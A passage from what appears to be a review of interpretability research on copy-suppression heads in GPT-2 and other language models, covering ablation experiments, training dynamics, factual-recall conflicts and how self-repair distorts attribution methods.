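Here $\pi$ is the model's original distribution and $\pi'$ is the distribution after ablation. $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its mean. For example, if the average divergence is 0.100 with this replacement and 0.023 with CSPA, CSPA explains 77% of the effect.

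The next table gives the results on OpenWebText, along with two stricter tests of the head's attention.

| What remains of the head | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Original output, but only from strongly predicted tokens (QK part) | 95.2% |
| Original attention, but only the suppression of the attended token (OV part) | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions (CSPA) | 76.9% |
| Original output, with attention recomputed from unembedding directions alone | 25% |
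| The same, with related tokens included and a fitted scale and offset for each token | 61% |

The OV restriction loses 18.9 percentage points, the QK restriction loses 4.8, and the two together lose 23.1, almost the sum of their separate losses. Most of the unexplained remainder is therefore in what the head writes. Some of it is probably suppression of related words, because CSPA discards any suppression of "wrapping" beyond what comes from its overlap with "Wrap".

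The QK part of CSPA only selects positions and leaves the head's attention weights there unchanged, so the 95.2% shows that the attention that matters goes to predicted tokens, but not how the head finds them. The recomputed versions test that, and they do much worse. The head evidently uses other information in the residual stream that accompanies a prediction. On the name task, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more to the head's attention than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents. One clue may be that the head attended most to a capitalised word in 39 of the 57 worst failures of the fitted version.

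The idealised test also simplifies the keys. When the team reduced the key at an important token to that token's context-free embedding, the head's attention to it fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. So the surrounding text also affects how strongly the head attends to a token.

The 76.9% figure has two further weaknesses. Many other heads in the last three layers score above 50% on the separate OV and QK restrictions, although none scores as high as head 10.7 on the full test. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than if ordinary heads scored near zero. The result also depends on the metric, partly because KL divergence gives most weight to tokens that already have high probability under the model, while loss depends on the token that actually comes next, however unlikely it was. CSPA reproduces 82% of the head's net effect on loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases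 aren't allowed to cancel. It does best where removing the head changes the predictions most, explaining 88.1% of the effect by KL divergence in the top 1% of cases.

### Anti-induction and larger models

Copy suppression explains the result on repeated random tokens. When a sequence contains A followed by B and later reaches A again, induction heads predict B. Researchers studying induction heads had also found *anti-induction heads*, which attend to the earlier B and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues argue that a copy-suppression head can do this without a separate mechanism for recognising repeated sequences and predicting against them, because the induction heads have already predicted B and B is in the context.

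If this is right, the same heads should suppress names in the name task and B in random sequences. Across several families of models, heads' scores for the two behaviours correlated strongly among heads with positive scores on both, and head 10.7 ranked first on each. The correspondence is weaker when copy suppression is measured on ordinary text, where some heads show only one of the two behaviours.

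The evidence from other models is less detailed. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among that model's three most negative heads on the name task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the mechanism doesn't depend on sharing a matrix. In the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, some heads suppress copying on ordinary text, but their direct effects are much smaller. Llama-2's heads don't divide into positive and negative groups on the name task.

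One possible reason for the smaller effects is that larger models spread suppression over more heads. But suppression can involve many heads in small models too. *Copying Before Suppression* identified 15 heads that reduce support for the repeated name in one model of 160 million parameters and 14 in another.

The negative write can also occur without the rest of the mechanism. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy-suppressing heads in small models trained to sort lists. Their OV circuits may resemble that of GPT-2's head 10.7, which is useful because it corrects an earlier prediction. But the sorting models' heads work in parallel with the copying head, so they have no earlier prediction to correct. They also make the model slightly more confident in the right answer.

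*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a closer parallel in a larger model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When a question contains a negation, five heads help make the answer that would otherwise have been right less likely. Resetting their outputs to the values from the question without negation undid 21.4% of the shift between the two answers, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. For head 31.13, resetting only the information it took from the answer's own tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable. So when the question is negated, this head uses information from the answer's tokens in the context and either lowers that answer's probability or raises it less. Negation seems to be the trigger, though, and the experiment doesn't test whether the head also needs an earlier prediction.

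### A head that avoids its own token

Head 1.5 in GPT-2 small also treats repeated words unusually, but it doesn't perform copy suppression. It attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not from "cat" to itself or to an earlier "cat". When no related word is available, it attends to the start of the text. Removing the position information or the first attention layer barely changes this pattern, so word order hardly matters.

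This is surprising because a vector normally resembles itself more than anything else. The explanation lies in the symmetric part of the head's QK matrix, $(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top)/2$. The rest of the matrix contributes nothing to a token's score with itself. The symmetric part has perpendicular eigenvectors $p_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so the score between tokens $x$ and $y$ is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y)$$

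When $y = x$, the products become squares, so negative eigenvalues can only lower the score. Suppose one direction, with $\lambda = 1$, represents "animal", and another, with $\lambda = -1$, distinguishes one animal from another. If "dog" is (1, 1) and "cat" is (1, −1) along these directions, "dog" scores 1 + 1 = 2 with "cat" but 1 − 1 = 0 with itself. In the real head, attention is highest between tokens with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and lower between identical ones.

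An experiment that changed only the negative eigenvalues supports this explanation. Setting them to zero raised the tokens' scores with themselves, and making them positive raised these scores further. Words in the same category still attended to each other. The number of negative eigenvalues is much weaker evidence, because 33 of the 64 examined were negative and a random matrix would have about as many. The negative eigenvalues matter because the token vectors have large components along their directions.

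Head 1.5 avoids attending to a token, while head 10.7 attends to a token and lowers its logit. In layer 1, the model also has little of a prediction to suppress. The eigenvalue experiment changed attention scores calculated from the weights and didn't measure the model's output, so the purpose of head 1.5's avoidance is unknown.

### When the context contradicts a memorised fact

Copy suppression is also relevant when a prompt contains a false statement. The model can repeat the statement or give the answer it learned in training. Several studies have found heads that favour the learned answer, but the studies differ on whether these heads recall facts, suppress false statements or suppress copying in general.

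Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied prompts that state the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. They paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital. Larger models in the Pythia family gave the memorised capital more often, especially for countries that appear frequently in the training data.

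In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, direct logit attribution identified heads that favour the memorised capital, "Warsaw", over the false one in the prompt, "London". Multiplying the value vectors of one such "memory head", 15.7, by −0.7 raised the share of answers that repeated the prompt's false capital from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised the share of memorised answers to only about 50%.

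Yu and colleagues concluded that the head promotes geographical words because many of the main output directions in a singular value decomposition of its OV matrix corresponded to place names. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the decomposition doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses those names. The intervention doesn't show this either. A head that favours "Warsaw" over "London" may promote the first or suppress the second, and reversing its output would help "London" in both cases. The experiment therefore shows that the head strongly affects the competition between the two words, but not that it recalls the fact.

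*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined the logits of the false and true answers separately, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer (here "Google") over the true one ("Apple") on 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for about 70% of all the head contributions that favoured the true answer. Both attended to the false answer and lowered its logit, by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, but they didn't especially promote the true answer.

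Ortu and colleagues then increased these heads' attention from the last token to the false answer fivefold. Changing just these two attention values raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. The researchers interpreted this as strengthening factual recall by suppressing the false alternative.

These results leave open whether the heads distinguish true statements from false ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt. For example, the prompt contained a sentence naming Apple as the developer of the iPhone, followed by the same sentence without its last word, "Apple". Strengthening the heads should make the model give the true answer less often if they suppress copying in general, but should have little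 effect if they suppress only falsehoods.

Increasing the heads' attention made both models give the true answer less often. GPT-2 small gave it less than 90% of the time when attention was multiplied by five, and less than 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia also fell below 70% with a factor of ten, mostly continuing with "the" or "also" instead. This strongly favours general copy suppression, which does not depend on whether a predicted token is true and is what one would expect of head 10.7 from its weights.

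The multipliers make the heads far stronger than they normally are. Multiplying one attention weight after the softmax can push the sum of the weights well above one. On the original prompts, a factor of ten produced the true answer in 5,274 of 10,000 cases, but a factor of 100 produced it in only 70. The experiment is better evidence of what the heads write than of how much they suppress in normal use. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small. With factors up to ten, the model mostly kept repeating the false answer, so the benefit doesn't come from disturbing attention in general. They ran this control only on prompts with false statements, not on those with true ones.

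If the heads only suppress copying, the fact must come from somewhere else, often the prompt itself. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer is part of the subject's name, as in a question about who makes Microsoft Office. With a factor of ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Once the false answer is suppressed, the model may just copy a different word. Pythia, which stores more facts, improved from about 30% to 40% on prompts without the answer in the subject.

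Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had intended to include only facts that each model knows, but without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly, strengthening the two heads still raised the true answer's share from 5% to 46%, so the main effect doesn't depend on the faulty selection.

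The effect of strengthening the heads depends on the form of the prompt. When the second sentence was a question instead of a repetition, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without any intervention. With the heads strengthened, it gave the true answer in 94% of the cases where it gave either the true answer or the copied one. But it gave some other answer on about a third of the prompts, so it was right on only 64% of all prompts. This is again consistent with heads that remove a copied answer without supplying the right one.

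The importance of individual heads also varies by subject. Campregher and colleagues found two heads in the larger Pythia whose average effect was close to zero because they favoured the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Head 24.5 supported the false answer when it was a place and the true answer when it was a language. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites similar results from Li and colleagues (2025), who found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles after a slight change in how strongly the prompt conflicts with the fact. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't find a small group of heads that controls the outcome in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their best interventions raised the true answer's share from 15% to 22%. They note that the logit lens may simply work less well on that model.

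Suppression can also work in the other direction, with the context weakening a memorised fact. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) blocked attention from the tokens that name an entity to the text that contradicts what the model knows about it. Later MLP layers at the entity's name contributed much less to the memorised answer when early attention to that text was intact than when it was blocked. The context suppressed these layers much less when the entity appeared in an image rather than in text. In the text case, the context prevents other components from promoting the fact, whereas heads like 10.7 lower an answer after earlier components have promoted it.

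## Why does training produce components that suppress?

Head 10.7 lowers the scores of words that other parts of GPT-2 small have just raised. Training makes small changes to the weights that tend to lower the average loss, so the head most likely exists because it helped at some stage, even though weakening those other parts might seem simpler. McDougall and colleagues suggested three ways it might have helped, all of which they called speculative. The head might reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying, or cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for input and output tokens. They also warned that a head may form for one reason and end up useful for another. For example, head 10.7 may have started suppressing related words, such as "wrapping" after "Wrap", only after it had formed.

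### Reducing overconfidence

Raising the logit of a token that already has a probability near 1 can reduce the loss only slightly. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.99 and a component raises its logit by 1. If that token comes next, the loss falls by about 0.006. If a different one comes next, the loss rises by about 0.99. The increase therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than 99.4% of the time. When several components predict the same token, they can raise its logit higher than its accuracy justifies, and a head that lowers the logit again would reduce the average loss.

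To see whether negative heads have this effect, McDougall and colleagues measured how each head in GPT-2 small changes the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when it is spread widely. For each head, they computed the entropy of the final prediction, subtracted the head's direct contribution to the logits, and computed the entropy again. Most heads reduce entropy, as expected of components that help identify the next token. Head 10.7 increases it and stood out the most. Two other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10, also had noticeable effects. Some MLP neurons, known as entropy neurons, also regulate confidence.

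The team also measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, predictions with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The team scored GPT-2 small's overconfidence on a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is a model that is always completely certain. Most heads raise the score, while head 10.7 lowers it.

McDougall and colleagues add that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts their measurement that the head reduces overconfidence, since removing such a head should make the model more confident. The entropy result also suggests that the head lowers confidence, so they probably stated the change in the wrong direction. Either way, this single head has a large effect compared with the model's overall miscalibration.

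These results describe the finished model, and they don't favour overconfidence as the reason the head formed. A head that lowers the top prediction will usually spread probability more evenly, whatever made it useful. McDougall and colleagues accept that the effect on calibration may be incidental. They propose a better test, which is to find the texts on which a negative head helps most while it is forming. If overconfidence is the reason, the model should already be giving the wrong token such a high probability on those texts that raising it further would gain almost nothing.

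### Correcting copies and cancelling repetition

Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text. A model can therefore reduce its loss early in training by copying words from the context, even indiscriminately. A later head could then learn to suppress the copies that don't fit, such as a second "love" in "All's fair in love and". If this explanation is right, negative heads should form around the time copying appears. Researchers can test this on checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training.

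This explanation may also account for why a separate head makes the correction. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs, so a copying head has no information about how strongly the others are predicting the same word. A head in a later layer receives the sum of their predictions. The same argument applies to overconfidence.

The third explanation is that negative heads correct a side effect of *tied embeddings*, GPT-2 small's use of one matrix for input and output tokens. The current token's vector stays in the residual stream, where it has a large dot product with that token's own output direction, so without correction the model would tend to predict the current token again. If a negative head cancels this tendency, it should mostly attend to the current token early in training. McDougall and colleagues proposed this test but didn't report a result.

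The strongest negative heads were found in GPT-2 small and in Stanford's retrained versions of it, all of which have tied embeddings. Tying may strengthen suppression, but Pythia has copy suppression without it, so tying can't be the only cause. Pythia's developers also trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so copy suppression doesn't depend on dropout either.

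Head 10.7's weak suppression of function words such as "of" and "their" fits all three explanations. These words have unusually short output vectors in GPT-2 small. This may keep the model from predicting them too confidently, and it weakens the tendency to repeat them through the shared matrix. Because "of" is common in almost any text, seeing it once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again, so copying it would do little to improve the model's predictions.

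### When copying comes before suppression

Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin tracked copying and suppression through training in *Copying Before Suppression*. They used indirect object identification, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once, and compared only the logits of the two names, so random guessing would be right half the time. In Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy started near 50%, fell to about a third within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and then rose to nearly 100%.

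When its accuracy was lowest, the 160-million-parameter model gave the repeated name, which was wrong, an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. On about 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name. Meanwhile, the model was getting better at predicting ordinary text, with its loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in other training runs. Across nine runs with models of the same size but different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%.

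Part of the cause lies at the second mention of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream there with random vectors of the same length in layers 3 to 5 of the 160-million-parameter model. At the lowest point in training, this raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names from −0.753 to 0.167. At the end of training, it lowered the difference from 3.790 to −0.336. What the model represents at that position therefore hurts its answer early on but is essential to it by the end of training.

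To find the heads responsible for the early preference, researchers replaced the output of one head at a time in the 160-million-parameter model. They selected the 21 heads, out of 144, whose replacement helped the right name. They then tested these heads as a group on new prompts, without changing the selection.

For this test, they used a *control-mean replacement*. They ran the model on sentences in which no name repeats and averaged each head's output at the final word over many names, in both orders. Then, on sentences with a repeated name, they replaced each head's output with this fixed average. This removes what the head wrote about the particular sentence without favouring a particular new name. Outputs taken from a single sentence about Alice might carry her name into the new sentence, and any improvement could come from the imported name. The sentences used for the average shared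 no names or templates with the test sentences.

The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804, 0.285 and 0.381, in order of model size, so these heads were pushing the models towards the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin also compared the selected heads in the smallest model with 200 groups of similar heads from the same layers. The selected heads' effect was 1.092 on this set of prompts, while the other groups' effects ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In another 160-million-parameter model, trained separately to provide more frequent checkpoints, the selected heads' effect was 0.319, barely above the best comparison group's 0.316.

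A further experiment showed that the heads copy the particular name they read. Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, so that it carried the other name. In the original 160-million-parameter model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the other name's rose by 2.3.

They then found the head in each finished model that contributed most to the preference for the right name, and examined it at earlier checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, this was head 8.9. When accuracy was lowest, the head gave 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit (−0.03). A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, that attention had risen to 85% and the effect had grown to −1.3. By the end of training, they were 93% and −6.2.

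### Giving an early model a mature head

The suppressing head developed as accuracy recovered, but that doesn't show it caused the recovery. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the finished model into the same head of the early model, taken from when accuracy was lowest. They left the rest of the early model unchanged, so the transplanted head operated on the early model's own activations. In all three models, the average preference switched to the right name.

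| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention at that point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same head's attention at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference after the transplant | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | 3.790 | 3.093 | 3.226 |
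| Share of the gap closed by the transplant | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The benefit of mature weights depends on which heads receive them. Transplanting them into eight randomly chosen heads closed −5%, 11% and 6% of the gap. In the 160-million-parameter model, multiplying the output of the early suppressing head by 16 raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the early head was not simply doing the right thing too weakly. Heads that promote the right name also contribute to the recovery. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature weights of eight such heads raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

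The transplant also indicates that the head didn't develop late simply because its inputs were missing. A mature head can work in an early model only if the layers before it already provide the information it needs, and they evidently provide at least some of it.

In two GPT-2 models that researchers at Stanford had trained independently, information about a repeated name also did harm before the main suppressor heads had much effect. At step 1,500, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output from a sentence without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 1.123 in one model and 1.472 in the other, so information about the repetition was already lowering it. Replacing the heads that would later become the main suppressors changed the difference by only about −0.002. By the end of training, replacing those heads lowered it by 1.928 in the first model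 and 1.506 in the second.

The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo is more limited because the experiment didn't identify copying or suppressing heads. Early in training, the model's accuracy was 43.7%, and replacing the residual stream at the second mention raised the logit difference by just 0.045. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 5.137, so the role of that position had clearly reversed.

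Dahiya and Blondin can't explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies names, or the order may come from the training data. To tell which, researchers would need to change the data or interfere with copying during training and see how suppression changes.

Of McDougall and colleagues' three explanations, the correction of naive copying fits these results best. Pythia has no tied embeddings to compensate for, and the wrong name's probability of 2.4% is far below the range in which extra confidence stops helping. But this evidence is indirect. The suppressing heads may have formed because of their effects on very different text, and Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether these heads respond to an earlier prediction, as head 10.7 does.

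### Can a component be harmful by nature?

Some attention heads in Pythia and GPT-2 small lower the logit of a name that appears in the text, and whether this helps depends on which name it is. Pythia's head 8.9 lowers the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly, while GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the right name on the same kind of sentence, which makes the model do worse.

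Whether suppression helps also depends on the text. Even on web pages, where head 10.7 reduces the average loss, McDougall and colleagues found that its direct effect hurts the prediction at almost as many positions as it helps. Many heads that help on average also often do harm. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 on more than half.

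A component's role can also change during training. The copying heads that at first lowered Pythia's accuracy did much less harm later, and in the original 160-million-parameter model the group eventually became useful. A head's weights can show that it suppresses whatever it attends to, but not whether it is harmful, because that depends on what the rest of the model is predicting at the time.

### Expression and suppression as an axis

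In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest that the opposition between expressing and suppressing tokens "may be fundamental" to how neural networks organise their computation, and compare it to excitation and inhibition in the brain. Their evidence comes from *susceptibilities*, a measure that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities*.

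The method changes a model's weights slightly instead of replacing its activations. Take an attention head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows some context $x$. The researchers make many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. They then ask whether the changes to $C$ that increase the loss on text in general also make $y$ harder to predict:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

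Here $L$ is the average loss over all text, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and $\phi_C$ is the increase in average loss caused by changing only the weights of $C$. The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. If damage to the head makes $y$ harder to predict by more than the average amount, the susceptibility $\chi$ is negative, and the researchers say the head *expresses* $y$. If damage makes $y$ easier to predict, $\chi$ is positive, and the head *suppresses* $y$.

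One two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers has 16 heads. Calculating a susceptibility for each head gave every token in context a list of 16 numbers, and principal component analysis found the directions along which these lists vary most. A single direction accounted for 98.81% of the variance after 900 training steps and 95.19% at the end of training, and every head had the same sign along it. Tokens that most heads express, such as spaces and the beginnings of words, were at one end of this direction, and tokens that most heads suppress, such as word endings, were at the other.

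Susceptibilities detect meaningful differences. For one head, "to" had a positive susceptibility as an ordinary English word and a negative one as part of a LaTeX command for typesetting mathematics. The second-largest direction of variation in the susceptibilities separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other heads. Baker and colleagues found this separation in all four models they trained. They interpret it as the induction circuit expressing repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them.

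The size of the first direction is less impressive than it looks. The formula compares each token's loss with the average, so susceptibilities average zero over the training text. A token can count as suppressed just because damaging a head raises its loss less than it raises the loss of other tokens. Some tokens would therefore count as suppressed even if every head helped to predict every token.

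The estimation method may also explain part of the agreement between heads. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. Baker and colleagues calculate one of those averages, that of $\ell_{xy} - L$, from samples in which all the model's weights vary. This average is the same for every head, so it pushes all the heads' susceptibilities for a given token in the same direction.

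Baker and colleagues label this direction "word segmentation", the model's ability to tell where words begin and end, so the researchers do not always interpret it as a division between expression and suppression. It was most dominant at step 900 of training, before the induction circuit had formed, when different kinds of token were still mostly mixed together. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed it before sorting 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They regarded it as variation common to all the tokens, which would hide the differences between them. They then found 510 interpretable clusters, such as opening brackets in functions and words that begin sentences.

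It is also unclear how this kind of suppression relates to suppression by negative heads. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with changes in loss after ablation for two heads on two kinds of text, and found almost no correlation. A head with a positive susceptibility for a token therefore doesn't necessarily lower that token's logit.

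## How does suppression mislead ablation and attribution?

Ablation and direct logit attribution can give very different estimates of a component's effect if a later component suppresses what it writes. Suppose a copying head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary", and a later head subtracts 70% of whatever the first head added, here 1.4. Direct logit attribution assigns 2.0 to the copying head. But if a researcher ablates the copying head, the later head has nothing to suppress, so its −1.4 disappears too and the logit falls by only 0.6.

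This shortfall is an example of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which direct logit attribution measures. In the example, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. The later head only stops opposing the ablated head, although the term "self-repair" suggests that something takes over the ablated head's work.

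### Suppressors and backups

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small's name circuit and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total rise. Almost all of their share came from copy suppression switching off, because the name movers control how much the negative heads suppress on this task.

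The backup name movers instead take over the copying. The weights suggest that when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. The name movers therefore inhibit the backups by redirecting their attention, and ablation removes this inhibition. Most backup heads hardly respond to the part of the name movers' output that lies along the name's unembedding direction, so they must respond to some other signal. Rushing and Nanda speculate that a head may also write a signal that its task is done. When they added three times the output of one GPT-2 medium head back into that head's own input, its direct effect shrank.

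One suppressor can also compensate for another. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the loss to this path. This interaction also helps explain why removing both negative heads changes the circuit's logit difference much more than removing either alone. Head 10.7 is in an earlier layer, so it can't respond to the removal of head 11.10. Head 11.10 probably has little left to suppress when head 10.7 is active, and suppresses more when head 10.7 is removed.

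### Self-repair beyond the name task

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the model's top answer, a later attention layer often promoted it more, and late MLP layers suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing less. Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't explain the effect here, as Wang and colleagues had suggested it might for backup heads in GPT-2.

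Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose. Part of the response came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that lowered the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the head was ablated. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

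Some self-repair involves no suppressor at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they offer this figure only as a rough indication.

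The softmax inside an attention head can compensate for ablation too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with a value of 1 and ignores a third with a value of 0, so its output is 1. Ablating either of the two attention scores makes the softmax move all the attention to the other position, and the output is still 1. The output changes only when both scores are ablated. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for each score is also close to zero in such cases, so methods that estimate importance from gradients underrate whatever produced the scores.

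### Was the opposition already there?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They point out that an ablation tests only one altered value, so it can't show whether a component switches on when a signal is lost or responds in proportion to the signal all along.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They changed the core's activation in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer. Its contribution was close to a straight line:

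$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*. For one neuron in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line on true statements has an intercept of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is halfway to reversal and carries no information about the answer, and +0.40 when the core is fully reversed. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and call it self-repair, although the neuron follows the same line throughout.

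Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had picked components whose output tokens concern truth or falsity, so the proportion may not hold for the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads after the main name movers followed a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Head 11.10 followed a curve, which became a line once Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7. This is consistent with head 11.10 responding largely to what remains after head 10.7 acts.

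These results are good evidence that the response is gradual, although a curve fitted the intermediate steps better than the line. They are weaker evidence that the response has a single explanation. Six of the seven heads in the name circuit are name movers or backups, which copy names rather than write against them. Their slopes are negative because they copy more when the main name movers copy less. A negative slope can therefore come from a negative write or from attention redirection, and we can't tell which from the line alone.

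### Erasure in the residual stream

Sometimes a later component cancels an output that had nothing to do with the prediction, perhaps to free space in the residual stream. In the four-layer model from *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, six heads in layer 2 cancel most of what head 0.2 writes.

Direct logit attribution ignores this cancellation. Head 0.2's output happens to align with the unembedding directions of a few tokens, including "bottom". On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method therefore gives the head a positive score for raising "bottom" above "top". The experimenters replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated pieces of text, and its apparent contribution barely changed. The same test greatly changed the scores of other highly rated heads, as it should if those heads were using the prompt. Head 0.2 seems to support "bottom"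 regardless of the text, and the six later heads receive negative scores for removing that support.

Adding the seven heads' scores would give a more accurate total. A researcher who ranks heads one at a time would instead find one strong promoter and several suppressors of "bottom" that have little to do with the answer. On 30 ordinary texts, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of head 0.2's apparent effect. The experiments show that the cancellation happens, but not what purpose it serves, and they cover only one head in one small model.

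Newer work suggests that cancellation is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers write at the same token. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart didn't. When they doubled one layer's output in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the removed output instead, which would look like self-repair in an ablation study.

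The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 directions in which a layer wrote most and estimated how the next layer would respond to a small change along each. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and around +0.5, which reinforces it. This is hard to explain as freeing space, because if the next layer erases information, only that layer can use it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that one layer writes several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write hundreds, thousands and millions as possible interpretations before the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones.

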